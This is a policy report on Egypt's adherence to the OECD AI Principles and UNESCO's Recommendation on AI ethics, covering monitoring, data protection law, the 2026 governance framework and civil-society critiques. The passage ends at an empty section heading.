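# Egypt's adherence to the OECD AI Principles and its other international AI commitments

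## What did Egypt commit itself to when it adhered to the OECD AI Principles?

In March 2021 Egypt adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding international standard on how governments, companies and others should develop and use AI. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compare policies and agree on common standards. Egypt is not a member, but the Recommendation is also open to non-members. Any state that formally adheres to it, member or not, is called an Adherent.

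Egypt also takes part in several other international efforts on AI. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021, and Egyptian officials join talks on AI at the United Nations, the African Union and the Arab League. These forms of participation carry different obligations. Sending a delegate to a meeting commits a government to nothing. Endorsing a summit declaration puts its support on the public record, but there is usually no procedure for checking what it does afterwards. Adhering to a standard is a formal act, and other adherents can reasonably ask later what the government has done to follow it. None of these steps guarantees that ministries or companies will change their behavior.

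### The ten principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) currently contains ten points, known as the OECD AI Principles. The first five are values for everyone who builds or uses AI, and the other five are recommendations to governments. The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted the Recommendation at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and a month later the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

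| Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI should benefit people and the planet and help to reduce inequality. |
| 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Those who build or run AI should respect rights such as privacy, equality and free expression, and keep humans able to oversee it. |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it affects badly should learn enough to challenge the result. |
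| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work safely throughout their life, even under foreseeable misuse. |
| 1.5 Accountability | Those who build or run AI should answer for it, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage. |
| 2.1 Research and development | Governments should consider long-term public funding for research and open datasets. |
| 2.2 An inclusive AI ecosystem | Governments should widen access to data, computing power and connectivity. |
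| 2.3 Governance and policy environment | Governments should review their rules, consider controlled trials of AI, and work with other countries so that their rules fit together. |
| 2.4 Skills and the labour market | Governments should teach people to use AI and support workers who lose their jobs to it. |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Governments should share knowledge, promote common technical standards and measure progress with comparable indicators. |

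The five values apply to the Egyptian state both when it writes rules for others and when it uses AI itself. As an adherent, the government should promote and implement them across the country. The Recommendation also addresses "AI actors", which include any organisation that deploys or operates an AI system, so a ministry that used AI to sort benefit claims would be covered.

The recommendations to governments are loosely worded. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research, and they should adapt their regulations "as appropriate". The recommendations set no deadline or minimum level of spending, and they don't require governments to pass a law on AI. A government with a national strategy, a training programme and some research grants could plausibly claim to have acted on most of them, and it would be hard to show that any adherent had broken them.

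### Legal force and monitoring

States can make legally binding promises to each other, usually by treaty, or political ones. A state that breaks a treaty faces a legal claim from the other parties, while one that neglects a political promise risks criticism and some loss of standing. The OECD produces both kinds of instrument. Its *Standard-Setting Review* (2021) classes Decisions and treaties, such as the convention against bribing foreign officials, as binding, and places Recommendations in the much larger non-binding group.

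The OECD defines a Recommendation as a political commitment that carries "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" its principles. Egypt therefore committed only to do its best. The Recommendation provides for no penalty, no complaints procedure and no body that could rule on whether a country has complied.

The OECD maintains that its standards work well without legal force. Its annual update on standard-setting attributes their high level of implementation to the evidence behind them, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews that follow (OECD, 2025). The point about consensus fits Egypt poorly. OECD members approve each text together in the Council, so they have in a sense negotiated their own commitments. Egypt has no seat there and adhered to a finished document, so more depends on the toolkits and reviews in its case.

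The OECD follows up mainly through surveys. According to its five-year report to its Council (OECD, 2024), it invites national contact points twice a year to describe their countries' AI policies, with details such as budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which in January 2024 held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the European Union and the 46 countries that had adhered by then. Because governments describe their own work, an entry is decent evidence that a policy exists but weak evidence that it has changed anything. The report's conclusion that adherents are implementing the Recommendation relies heavily on this survey, although the OECD also drew on two earlier implementation reports and a questionnaire to delegates.

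The OECD's digital policy committee must report to the Council again by May 2029, within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. These reports cover the adherents as a group, and the Recommendation does not require a review of any single country.

### How Egypt came to adhere

Egypt's involvement began before the Recommendation existed. A group of more than 50 experts from governments, business, universities, trade unions and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out the principles. The OECD's digital policy committee then turned their work into a draft, which it approved in March 2019. The OECD (2024) describes Egypt's part in one line of its review of the country's AI policy, saying that Egypt "contributed to the final drafting".

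Egyptian accounts differ on how large a role Egypt played in the drafting. Alaa El-Din reports in *Egypt partakes in drafting OECD Recommendations on AI*, a short item in Daily News Egypt, that the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology took part. This is close to the OECD's version. The National Council for AI, which oversees Egypt's national AI strategy, claims much more in its *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023). It writes that Egypt has "taken a leading role in drafting" several sets of AI ethics guidelines, from organisations including the OECD, UNESCO and the G20.

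The evidence supports the view that Egypt contributed to the OECD text, but not that it played a leading role. The word "final" suggests that Egypt joined late, after the experts had settled much of the content. In its own histories of the Recommendation, the OECD credits the expert group and the committee and does not single out Egypt. Even the review's modest line is not fully independent evidence, because OECD staff prepared the review in close co-operation with the communications ministry. The council's sentence may be a fairer description of Egypt's work elsewhere, such as at UNESCO, where Egypt held the vice-chair of the expert group on AI ethics.

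Egypt took part in drafting the Principles but adhered to them only in March 2021, according to the OECD's review, about 22 months after the first governments signed up. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the original adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time and six non-members, and Egypt is not among them.

Alaa El-Din reports that Egypt translated the Recommendation into Arabic to extend its reach in the region. The OECD recognises only the English and French versions as official, but the Recommendation invites adherents to spread the text, so the translation is a small example of Egypt doing what it had signed up to do.

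In October 2021, Egypt and the OECD signed a memorandum of understanding for a three-year Egypt Country Programme, meant to support Egypt's development goals and bring its policies closer to OECD standards. AI came under the programme's second pillar, on innovation and digital transformation. The programme produced a study of how far Egypt had implemented the ten principles, which adherence alone does not provide, and the OECD published it as the 2024 review.

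### The "first Arab and African country" claim

The OECD and the Egyptian government both describe Egypt as the first Arab and African country to adhere, and the OECD's lists support this. None of the OECD's members is an Arab or African state, and the six non-members that signed in May 2019 were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023, according to the OECD's report to its Council, there were eight non-member adherents: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. (Colombia and Costa Rica had become OECD members in the meantime.) Egypt was the only Arab or African country among them, and nothing suggests that another had joined earlier and then withdrawn.

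Egypt is no longer the only Arab adherent. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which counts it "among 10 non-OECD member states" without naming the others. The eight non-member adherents of 2023 and Saudi Arabia make nine. The tenth may be the European Union, which the OECD had begun to count as an adherent by May 2024, or a country that joined later.

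The current number of adherents is uncertain for the same reason. The OECD's overview of the principles still gives the May 2024 figure of 47, which probably excludes Saudi Arabia. A second African country may have adhered since December 2023, but there is no firm evidence that one has, and it would not affect Egypt's claim to have been the first in Africa.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD has changed the text twice since Egypt accepted it in 2021. In November 2023 the OECD Council rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Under the new wording, a system's objectives may be implicit as well as explicit, and a system may keep adapting after release.

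The revision of 3 May 2024 went further and changed the principles themselves. Its most concrete addition is a safety provision under which people should have mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely retire an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The 2023 charter of Egypt's National Council for AI already stated, similarly, that humans must be able to modify, stop or retire a system.

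The Council also added language on disinformation, intentional and unintentional misuse, and environmental sustainability. It expanded the passages on tracing an AI system's data and decisions and on managing risk, and moved them to the accountability principle. It added an explicit call for companies to conduct business responsibly, which includes working with their suppliers and users to deal with risks. The main change for governments was a stronger call to make their AI rules compatible with those of other countries.

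The 2024 revision of the principles most likely applies to Egypt without any further action on its part. The Recommendation has no clause that asks earlier adherents to confirm their commitment after a revision, and none that lets them keep the old version. The OECD's count of adherents suggests that it carried everyone over. On the day of the revision, the OECD (2024) announced 47 adherents, "now including the EU", which matches the 46 countries of the previous December plus the European Union. The OECD's overview also attributes the update to the adherents themselves.

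If the Principles were a treaty, assuming that Egypt's adherence covers the 2024 changes would be a big step, because a state is normally free to refuse an amendment. The assumption matters less for a promise of best efforts. Egypt also had a way to give its views on the changes, since the OECD describes it as a regular contributor to the working party on AI governance that prepared them.

### Why Egypt is not in the Global Partnership on AI

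Egypt adheres to the OECD AI Principles but is not a member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), in which governments and experts work together on responsible AI. Fifteen founding members launched GPAI in 2020, and it merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. The OECD counted 44 member countries in the merged partnership, and 46 after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026.

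The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets out the requirements for membership. A country must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, which Egypt does. It must also show a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. Members pay €20,000 a year. Existing members decide on applications by consensus, so a single objection can block an applicant.

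Egypt has had looser ties with the partnership. According to the OECD's review, Egyptian experts have taken part in the partnership's working groups on responsible AI, data governance, and commercialisation and innovation. Alaa El-Din reports that Egypt joined as an observer. Neither amounts to membership. The working groups draw on more than 500 specialists from universities, companies, civil society and government. The plenary decides on policy and new members, and observers may speak there but have no part in the decisions.

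The OECD's membership list doesn't explain why countries are absent, so it is unclear whether Egypt applied to the partnership and failed to win consensus or never applied. Of the eight OECD non-members that had adhered to the Principles by December 2023, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are also outside the partnership. Conversely, India, Senegal and Serbia were in the merged partnership in July 2024, although none of them was on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 and joined the partnership eight months later.

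## How far has Egypt put the OECD principles into practice?

Egypt has applied the OECD principles mainly through strategies and guidelines, and has moved more slowly on laws. The OECD's May 2024 review provides the fullest evidence. Since then, Egypt has adopted a second national AI strategy, issued the regulations required under its data protection law, and published a framework for governing AI. As of mid-2026, it had no law on AI itself.

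### How the OECD carried out its review

The OECD set out what Egypt had done on each of the ten principles and recommended next steps. It also compared Egypt with other countries on measures such as research output and investment in start-ups. It used the 2019 text of the principles, not the 2024 revision.

OECD staff interviewed people online in 2022 and visited Egypt that November. The people they name include officials from the ministries of justice, health, agriculture and labour, founders and managers of AI start-ups, employees of companies such as Dell, and academics. No human rights organisation is on the list. This omission matters most for the first five principles, which concern values such as privacy and equality. People who build or promote AI know from experience about shortages of money and computer chips, but are less likely to know whom a system has harmed.

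The review's criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise, because the communications ministry took part in the review and had little reason to exaggerate its own shortcomings.

### What the OECD found

The main document on the first five principles is the Charter for Responsible AI, which the National Council for AI launched in April 2023. It contains 13 general principles and 16 implementation guidelines. Its rules on disclosing the use of AI and on challenging results closely follow OECD principle 1.3. Egyptian officials told the OECD that the Charter was meant to raise awareness and to show investors that Egypt follows international practice, neither of which involves enforcement. The Charter also sets stricter safety expectations for "sensitive or mission-critical" systems without defining them, which makes those expectations hard to apply.

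The OECD considered Egypt's first national AI strategy a good foundation but found no public budget dedicated to it. Officials said the government had set money aside since 2020, mostly for the communications ministry. Other ministries had no clear duty to contribute, and each joint project needed its own budget approval, which sometimes halted projects that already had funding. Research funding was also limited. Egypt's main science fund invited proposals for AI projects only in 2019 and 2020, with grants of about $100,000 each.

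Some projects produced working systems. The communications ministry's Applied Innovation Centre built software that transcribes judges' sentences in court and an application that screens for diabetic eye disease.

Computing power was scarce. Several universities and public bodies owned supercomputers, but these often lacked the specialised chips that AI needs. Start-ups had trouble importing such chips, and the fall of the Egyptian pound made them more expensive. Officials admitted that they didn't know how much suitable equipment the country had.

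The figures on skills were also poor. Over 56% of Egyptians had basic digital skills, but only 1.8% had advanced ones, the lowest share among Arab states. "Advanced" here means being able to write a computer program, so the figure is a weak measure of AI expertise. LinkedIn data for 2021 showed more AI-skilled workers leaving Egypt than arriving. The data cover only LinkedIn users, but start-up managers also told the OECD that they could easily hire beginners but lost them to foreign employers after training them.

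### Privacy, from principle to law

The Charter is more specific about privacy than OECD principle 1.2, which calls for respect for privacy and data protection but leaves open how to achieve it. For example, under the Charter, an Egyptian company that wants to train an eye-screening system on hospital patients' scans should get the patients' permission beforehand, anonymise or encrypt data that identifies them, and obtain their written consent "according to applicable laws".

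The Charter isn't binding, so people whose data a company uses without permission need a law to rely on. Egypt's constitution protects privacy, and older laws dealt with particular abuses, such as recording people in private places. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2020 was the first to regulate personal data in general, and it gives people the right to see, correct and erase data about them. The communications ministry was supposed to issue executive regulations, the detailed rules needed to apply the law, within six months, but it still hadn't done so by the time of the OECD's review. The data protection centre that was to investigate companies and impose sanctions wasn't operating either. The OECD called this a critical gap and doubted that the Charter's privacy rules could work in practice without an enforceable law.

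Egypt now has both executive regulations for its Personal Data Protection Law and a centre to supervise it. The ministry issued the regulations on 1 November 2025, about five years after the law, but didn't make them public until December, according to Access Partnership's *Egypt Finalises Executive Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL)* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Regulations of the Personal Data Protection Law* gives 2 November as the date they took effect. The Personal Data Protection Centre supervises the law and publishes the regulations and compliance guidelines on its website, according to Mondaq's *The Issuance of the Executive Regulations of the Data Protection Law*.

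Organisations had a year to comply. They now need a licence or permit from the centre to hold or process personal data, send data abroad, or run surveillance cameras in public places, according to Clyde & Co's *Egypt regulatory update on data privacy* (2026). The eye-screening company would therefore have to apply for permission, and the centre could investigate it if patients had not agreed.

It is not yet known how firmly the centre will use its powers. The one-year grace period ended only at the start of November 2026, and there is no firm evidence yet that the centre has penalised anyone. Speakers at a panel discussion before the deadline, in which the centre took part, said that organisations would have to show "substantive and good faith compliance", according to Mondaq's *Egypt Personal Data Protection Law New Compliance Developments*. A week before the deadline, Rana (2026) pointed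 out in *As the Compliance Deadline Nears*, a legal analysis for the Egyptian site Masaar, that the law, the regulations and the centre's guidelines were inconsistent about the 90-day limit for deciding on licences. As a result, a company could apply in good time and still not know when to expect a decision.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. The OECD described it as an independent authority but also as linked to the communications ministry, which leads the government's promotion of AI. AFTE, an Egyptian group that campaigns for freedom of expression, says in its critique *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026) that the law contains vague provisions and gives that ministry broad powers. The centre might struggle to penalise the ministry's own AI projects.

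### What Egypt did about the OECD's recommendations

Data protection is the clearest case of Egypt doing what the OECD recommended. Elsewhere most of the follow-up consists of documents that bind nobody.

| What the OECD recommended in 2024 | What followed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Put the data protection law into effect and set up the centre | Regulations in November 2025; the centre now operates | Binding |
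| Build on the first strategy, with funding and action plans | A second strategy for 2025–2030 | Government policy, not law |
| Set targets and report interim results | A report on AI achievements in the first half of 2026 | None |
| Give developers more detailed guidance on the Charter | Guidelines for trustworthy AI and for generative AI, 2026 | Guidance |
| Open up government data | An open data policy, 2025 | Waits on a further law |
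| Assess whether existing laws are fit for AI | A governance framework in 2026; two draft AI laws | Guidance; the drafts are not in force |

President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi announced the second strategy in January 2025. Its six pillars, according to iAfrica, are governance, applications, data, infrastructure, support for innovation, and talent. These correspond fairly well to the weaknesses the OECD identified. It is less clear that the strategy has solved the problem of funding, since making infrastructure a priority does not provide the money to buy chips.

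Egypt shows some sign of progress on reporting. In September 2026 it approved a report on its AI achievements for the first half of the year, according to Al-Dostor's *مصر تعتمد تقرير إنجازات الذكاء الاصطناعي للنصف الأول من 2026* (2026). The OECD had wanted interim results that people could compare with targets, which is more demanding than a list of achievements.

Under the open data policy, the government will release no data until Egypt has a data governance law and regulations to go with it, as AFTE points out. AFTE adds that most government data isn't digitised and that much of the rest is in formats that algorithms can't easily read. Start-ups that hoped to train Arabic-language systems on public records may have to wait a long time.

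#### The 2026 framework

The National Council for AI published its governance framework in March 2026, along with the two sets of guidelines. It sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*, a newsletter item written with AI assistance:

- Red systems pose an unacceptable risk to sovereignty or fundamental rights, and the framework prohibits them.
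- Orange systems are high-risk, such as those for biometrics or critical infrastructure. They must pass checks before release and stay under oversight afterwards.
- Yellow systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes, need labels so that people know what they are dealing with.
- Green systems are ordinary software tools, with a voluntary code of conduct.

The framework is much more detailed than the Charter and draws on the OECD's review and UNESCO's readiness assessment. It also gives specific bodies responsibilities. For example, the communications ministry carries out the policy, and a state software engineering centre checks that systems conform.

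The framework probably has no legal force of its own, although it uses words like "prohibited" and "mandatory". The government intends to use its experience with the framework to draft an AI law, and there would be little need for one if the rules already bound everyone. A company that released a high-risk system without the required checks would most likely face a penalty only if it also broke an existing law, such as the data protection law, or its regulator's rules. Middle East AI News expects enforcement measures to accompany the guidelines but doesn't identify any.

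#### Draft laws and a possible third strategy

Amira Saber, a member of parliament, proposed an AI bill with 24 articles in May 2024. In August 2025 the head of the lower house's communications committee said that the government had prepared its own draft. In July 2026 AFTE said the government was still working on it.

The planning ministry also began working with the OECD on a national AI strategy, and the minister announced details on 8 September 2026, according to Al-Shorouk's *وزير التخطيط يعلن تفاصيل الاستراتيجية الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بالتعاون مع OECD* (2026). Whitehead (2026) reported in *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* that the minister described "intensive cooperation" to formulate the strategy, and noted that Egypt already had a national AI strategy under way.

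The new work may be a revision of the 2025–2030 strategy or a separate plan focused on the economy. The planning ministry manages Egypt's side of the OECD country programme, while the communications ministry leads AI policy, so the two ministries could also be working in parallel. In early October the planning minister and the OECD discussed launching a second phase of the country programme, according to Al-Dostor's *وزير التخطيط يبحث مع "OECD" إطلاق المرحلة الثانية للبرنامج القُطري* (2026). A separate strategy could further blur the division of duties on AI between ministries, which the OECD has already criticised as unclear.

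### Surveillance, courts and free expression

The OECD says little about whether the Egyptian state uses AI in ways that threaten rights. Its review's section on human rights mentions concerns that cameras and facial recognition invade privacy, as well as calls to limit their use by police, but only in relation to "many jurisdictions". The section doesn't discuss whether Egyptian police use facial recognition or what rules would apply if they did. Elsewhere, the review lists law enforcement among the fields of the Applied Innovation Centre's current and planned projects, but gives no further detail. The OECD names no rights organisation among its interviewees, so the lack of discussion is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

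AFTE compared the government's strategies and guidelines with the OECD's advice, the European Union's AI Act and human rights treaties. Its main concern is the range of uses in the second strategy. The first strategy concentrated on education, agriculture, health and water, while the second adds transport, energy, tourism, the courts and other fields, without a published assessment of how the earlier projects performed. AFTE argues that this reverses the OECD's advice to begin with a few low-risk uses and expand only after evaluating them.

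AFTE is most worried about the use of AI in courts. Under the strategy, AI could provide "legal assistance" during trials and assess claims by analysing the facts, the law and earlier rulings. Egyptian courts already use AI to transcribe judges' words, which carries modest risks because people can check the transcript. But an assessment of a claim could influence who wins the case, and the strategy doesn't explain what a judge should do with one. AFTE regards this as a threat to the right to a fair trial.

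The strategy also proposes to use AI to gauge public opinion. AFTE objects that the Egyptian authorities already control public opinion in various ways, so these tools could help them monitor and classify people who express dissent. Analysing survey answers, by contrast, would be fairly harmless.

AFTE bases this argument on what the strategy would permit. Its warning about surveillance is a prediction, since it documents no case in which Egyptian authorities used AI to monitor critics. Some of its technical points are also weak. It criticises the government for issuing guidelines on generative AI but not on neural networks, although today's generative systems are neural networks. It also calls for a classification of risks, which the March 2026 framework seems to provide.

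AFTE's complaint about consultation is stronger. It found that events held by the government's AI centre involved companies, technical experts, officials and international partners, but not parliament or civil society. The Charter is due for review every two years with input from experts, but AFTE found no information about who they are. The OECD, whose relations with the Egyptian government are very different from AFTE's, had also recommended involving civil society and the public more, both in the strategy and in carrying out the Charter.

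AFTE wants concrete legal duties that people could use to seek redress. It points out that Egypt already has some such duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects privacy, fair trials and free expression. Unlike the OECD principles, the covenant is binding, but it doesn't mention AI, so someone would have to argue in each case that an AI system violated it.

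### The case for waiting to regulate

Well before AFTE published its critique, Egyptian officials told the OECD why they were avoiding a general AI law. They feared that early regulation would discourage domestic and foreign investment while the industry was still small, and that complex rules would hurt start-ups more than large technology companies, which can afford lawyers. They considered existing laws on privacy, data and consumer protection sufficient for the time being, and thought that officials and companies needed to understand AI better before a new law could work.

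The point about small companies is reasonable. Egypt had only 21 active AI start-ups in 2021, according to figures the OECD cites, so a heavy licensing system could have done real damage. The claim that existing laws were sufficient was much weaker, because the most relevant of them was unenforceable at the time. That claim has become more plausible since November 2025, provided the data protection centre does its job.

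The investment argument also doesn't address AFTE's main concerns, which involve the state's own use of AI, such as a court assessing a claim or a ministry analysing public opinion. Egypt could restrict those uses by law without imposing any new duties on a start-up that makes shopping chatbots. Officials might still worry that such limits would slow public services, but that isn't the argument they gave the OECD.

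### What the Oxford Insights score measures

Egypt does well in a prominent annual index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, of how ready governments are to use and govern AI. In the 2025 edition, Egypt came first in Africa and 51st of 195 countries, up from 65th a year earlier and 111th in 2019, according to iAfrica. It scored 100 out of 100 for "policy capacity", which only the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia matched.

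Egypt's score of 100 is for the part of the Oxford Insights index that assesses whether a government can design and carry out AI policies that fit a clear national vision. It doesn't mean that Egypt has put its policies fully into practice. The assessment covers the resources available for that vision and engagement in international agreements, so Egypt's adherence to the OECD principles probably helped to raise the score. Citing the score as proof that Egypt has implemented the principles is therefore partly circular.

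Egypt's overall score was 57.5, so it scored much lower on other parts of the index. For resilience, which concerns a country's ability to cope with the social, economic and environmental pressures of AI, it scored 62.81, the highest in the Arab region but below Kenya's 69.68.

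## What has Egypt done under UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI?

Egypt's main step under the Recommendation has been a voluntary assessment of its readiness to apply it. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, developed the method, and Egypt's communications ministry launched the resulting report in September 2025. The Recommendation covers many of the same topics as the OECD principles but is longer and more specific about what governments shouldn't do with AI.

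### What the Recommendation asks of states

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture and the environment. Like the OECD text, it has no legal force, and states apply it "on a voluntary basis".

The clearest difference between the Recommendation and the OECD principles is that only the Recommendation names forbidden uses. Its section on proportionality states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people by their behavior and treating them better or worse as a result. The Recommendation defines neither term, so a government could argue that a camera network is ordinary policing and not mass surveillance.

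The Recommendation also goes further on ethical impact assessment, a study of whom a system might harm and how to prevent that harm. It says governments should adopt rules that set out a procedure for such studies, especially for public authorities. Under the Recommendation, an Egyptian ministry that wanted to use AI to gauge public opinion, as the 2025–2030 strategy proposes, should first ask whether AI is appropriate for the task, and then whether the system would violate human rights. The state should prohibit the system if it would violate them. The assessment should include external review and, "where appropriate", be open to the public.

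Under UNESCO's Recommendation, which Egypt adopted, courts that use AI need safeguards for judicial independence and human oversight. This fairly directly supports AFTE's objections to the government's plans for courts and public opinion.

Egypt's March 2026 governance framework meets some of these demands. But a state software centre checks high-risk systems, and this falls short of external review with public participation. The framework's ban on the riskiest systems could cover mass surveillance, depending on how officials interpret it.

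Under the Recommendation's chapter on monitoring, states should evaluate their own policies "credibly and transparently", but the chapter doesn't require them to send UNESCO the results. UNESCO's constitution does require members to report on what they have done about the agency's recommendations. When the states adopted the text, UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said the agency would ask them to "report regularly on their progress and practices", according to a copy of the announcement in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*. In such reports, governments describe their own actions, much as they do in the OECD's policy database.

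### Was Egypt an "early adopter"?

Egypt's Charter for Responsible AI calls the country an "early adopter". For the UNESCO Recommendation, this doesn't distinguish Egypt from other member states, because all 193 adopted it together in November 2021. Countries adhere to the OECD AI Principles individually, however, and Egypt did so early for its region.

The phrase could also refer to early action, on which Egypt's record is mixed. Egypt launched the Charter 17 months after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, which was reasonably quick. A university project also produced a code for the ethical use and development of AI in Egypt, with UNESCO support for 2022–2023. Ain Shams University's *Unesco Chairs* describes this as joint work with the Egyptian National Commission for UNESCO. It is unclear whether any ministry uses the code.

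In 2024 UNESCO was already helping 60 member states build the Recommendation into their laws and policies, so Egypt was not early with its readiness assessment.

### Egypt's part in the drafting

The OECD reports that Egypt was elected vice-chair of the ad hoc expert group that wrote the first draft. This may well be correct, but UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) doesn't confirm it, because it describes the group without naming its vice-chairs. The chair was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. Intelligent CIO, covering a 2020 speech by Egypt's communications minister, reported only that Egypt "was elected as a member" of the group.

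The OECD is probably referring to Golestan Radwan, who advised the minister and led work on the first national AI strategy. Her UN Environment Programme biography, *Golestan (Sally) Radwan*, describes her as "an expert and delegate of Egypt" to several organisations, including UNESCO. That fits the OECD's claim but doesn't prove that she was vice-chair.

UNESCO's director-general appointed the group's 24 members as "independent experts" from all of the agency's regions, so an individual rather than the Egyptian state would have held the vice-chair. If that individual was Radwan, the distinction was partly formal, since she also worked for the minister.

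The experts wrote the first draft between March and May 2020 and revised it after public and regional consultations that summer. Egypt's communications ministry hosted UNESCO's online consultation for the Arab states, according to Intelligent CIO. India Education Diary reports that more than 60 young people gave their views in separate sessions that July.

Governments then negotiated the text themselves in April and June 2021, with 102 member states taking part. Between the two sessions they worked through more than 300 amendments. The officers of these meetings came from Kuwait, Namibia, Spain, Slovenia, Mexico and Bangladesh. The rapporteur recorded reservations from states such as Russia, Iran and Singapore, but not from Egypt. Egypt evidently had no objection it wanted on the record, but this doesn't show how much it shaped the text.

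Egypt was therefore an active participant. The Charter's claim that it took "a leading role" rests largely on the unconfirmed vice-chair.

### How the readiness assessment works

UNESCO offers readiness assessments to "interested" states, so Egypt's decision to have one is better evidence of commitment than its support for the Recommendation in 2021. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sorts its questions into five dimensions.

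| Dimension | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether people can delete their personal data; whether courts can demand information about an AI system |
| Social and cultural | The gap between men and women in internet use; policies on AI's environmental impact |
| Scientific and educational | The number of AI-related doctorates per person; teaching on AI ethics |
| Economic | The share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills; company spending on research |
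| Technical and infrastructural | Access to electricity; the number of data centres per person |

UNESCO first secures high-level political support and forms a national team, which ideally includes the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, companies and civil society. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's help, and a wider group comments on the draft. UNESCO then works out a roadmap with the government and publishes the report. It doesn't use the results to rank countries.

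Egypt's communications ministry and UNESCO began the country's AI readiness assessment with consultations in four areas. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation* and Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt’s MCIT, UNESCO launch national AI Readiness Assessment* both list these as policies and legislation, culture and society, the economy, and scientific research and infrastructure. The lead expert was Mohamed Farahat, a lawyer in UNESCO's network of AI ethics specialists. He is apparently the Egyptian legal consultant of that name whom the United Nations lists as a member of its AI advisory body.

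The European Union paid for the assessment. The communications minister, Amr Talaat, launched the report in Giza. *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (Benamara, 2025) covered the event on 9 September.

### What the assessment found

The report wasn't public when the minister launched it, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. Farahat cites it in a 2026 paper, so UNESCO has probably released it since. Accounts of the launch describe its findings only in general terms and list no recommendations. EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025), for example, mentions "both gaps and opportunities" in Egypt's laws, policies, institutions and technology but doesn't specify any.

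Egypt's successes are easier to identify than its gaps. Middle East AI News reports that the assessment highlighted applications for detecting diseases early and a speech-to-text system for the justice sector that is more than 96% accurate. If that figure counts individual words, the system could get up to one word in 25 wrong. The assessment also found areas where innovation and ethics needed "greater alignment", but this is vague enough to apply to almost any country.

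#### The lead expert's own view

*Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (Farahat, 2026) is more specific about the gaps. Farahat considers Egypt ready to use AI in research but argues that it needs comprehensive frameworks for governance, data protection and ethics to prevent misuse. He doesn't discuss the March 2026 governance framework, which provides part of what he asks for. The paper gives his own opinion and deals mainly with science, so it can't replace the assessment.

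Farahat mainly criticizes Egypt for having no national strategy or guidelines for AI in science. He wants guidelines with a section on neurotechnology (devices that record or influence brain activity). For example, a laboratory that used AI to infer people's moods from brain scans would handle unusually private information, and general advice on chatbots would help it little.

His claim that there are no national guidelines seems too strong, since he also reports that Egypt's Supreme Council of Universities has guidelines on AI in university teaching and research, which it updated in February 2025. These may be too general for his purposes, but they are national and cover research.

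Some universities also have their own rules. Under Cairo University's 2024 policy, researchers must disclose their use of AI tools and obtain informed consent from participants. Students generally may not submit AI-generated work unless they have changed it in ways that show their own analysis.

At least one of Farahat's figures is doubtful. He puts Egypt 41st in the 2025 Oxford Insights index, ten places higher than iAfrica did.

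### What followed

Middle East AI News reports that the assessment's recommendations went into Egypt's second national AI strategy. This is hard to verify because the strategy came out eight months before the assessment report. The ministry took part in the assessment and could have used early results, but the strategy might equally have contained similar ideas already.

The March 2026 governance framework is a better example of follow-up because it came after the report. But it draws on both UNESCO's assessment and the OECD's review, so it is hard to tell which provisions are due to UNESCO.

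The government also plans a centre for responsible AI and a fund for AI research, according to Farahat. UNESCO's Recommendation suggests that countries set up national commissions on AI ethics, and the centre could do similar work if it were independent enough to criticise ministries.

UNESCO also trained Egyptian civil servants between March and May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO Trains Egyptian Civil Servants in Responsible AI Governance* (2026). The training was closely linked to the readiness report and EU support, the article says. One participant, from the internal audit and governance department of the higher education ministry, said she had learned how to avoid risks when using AI, "especially when dealing with sensitive data". Her comment is only weak evidence that ministries have changed how they work.

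### The limits of a joint assessment

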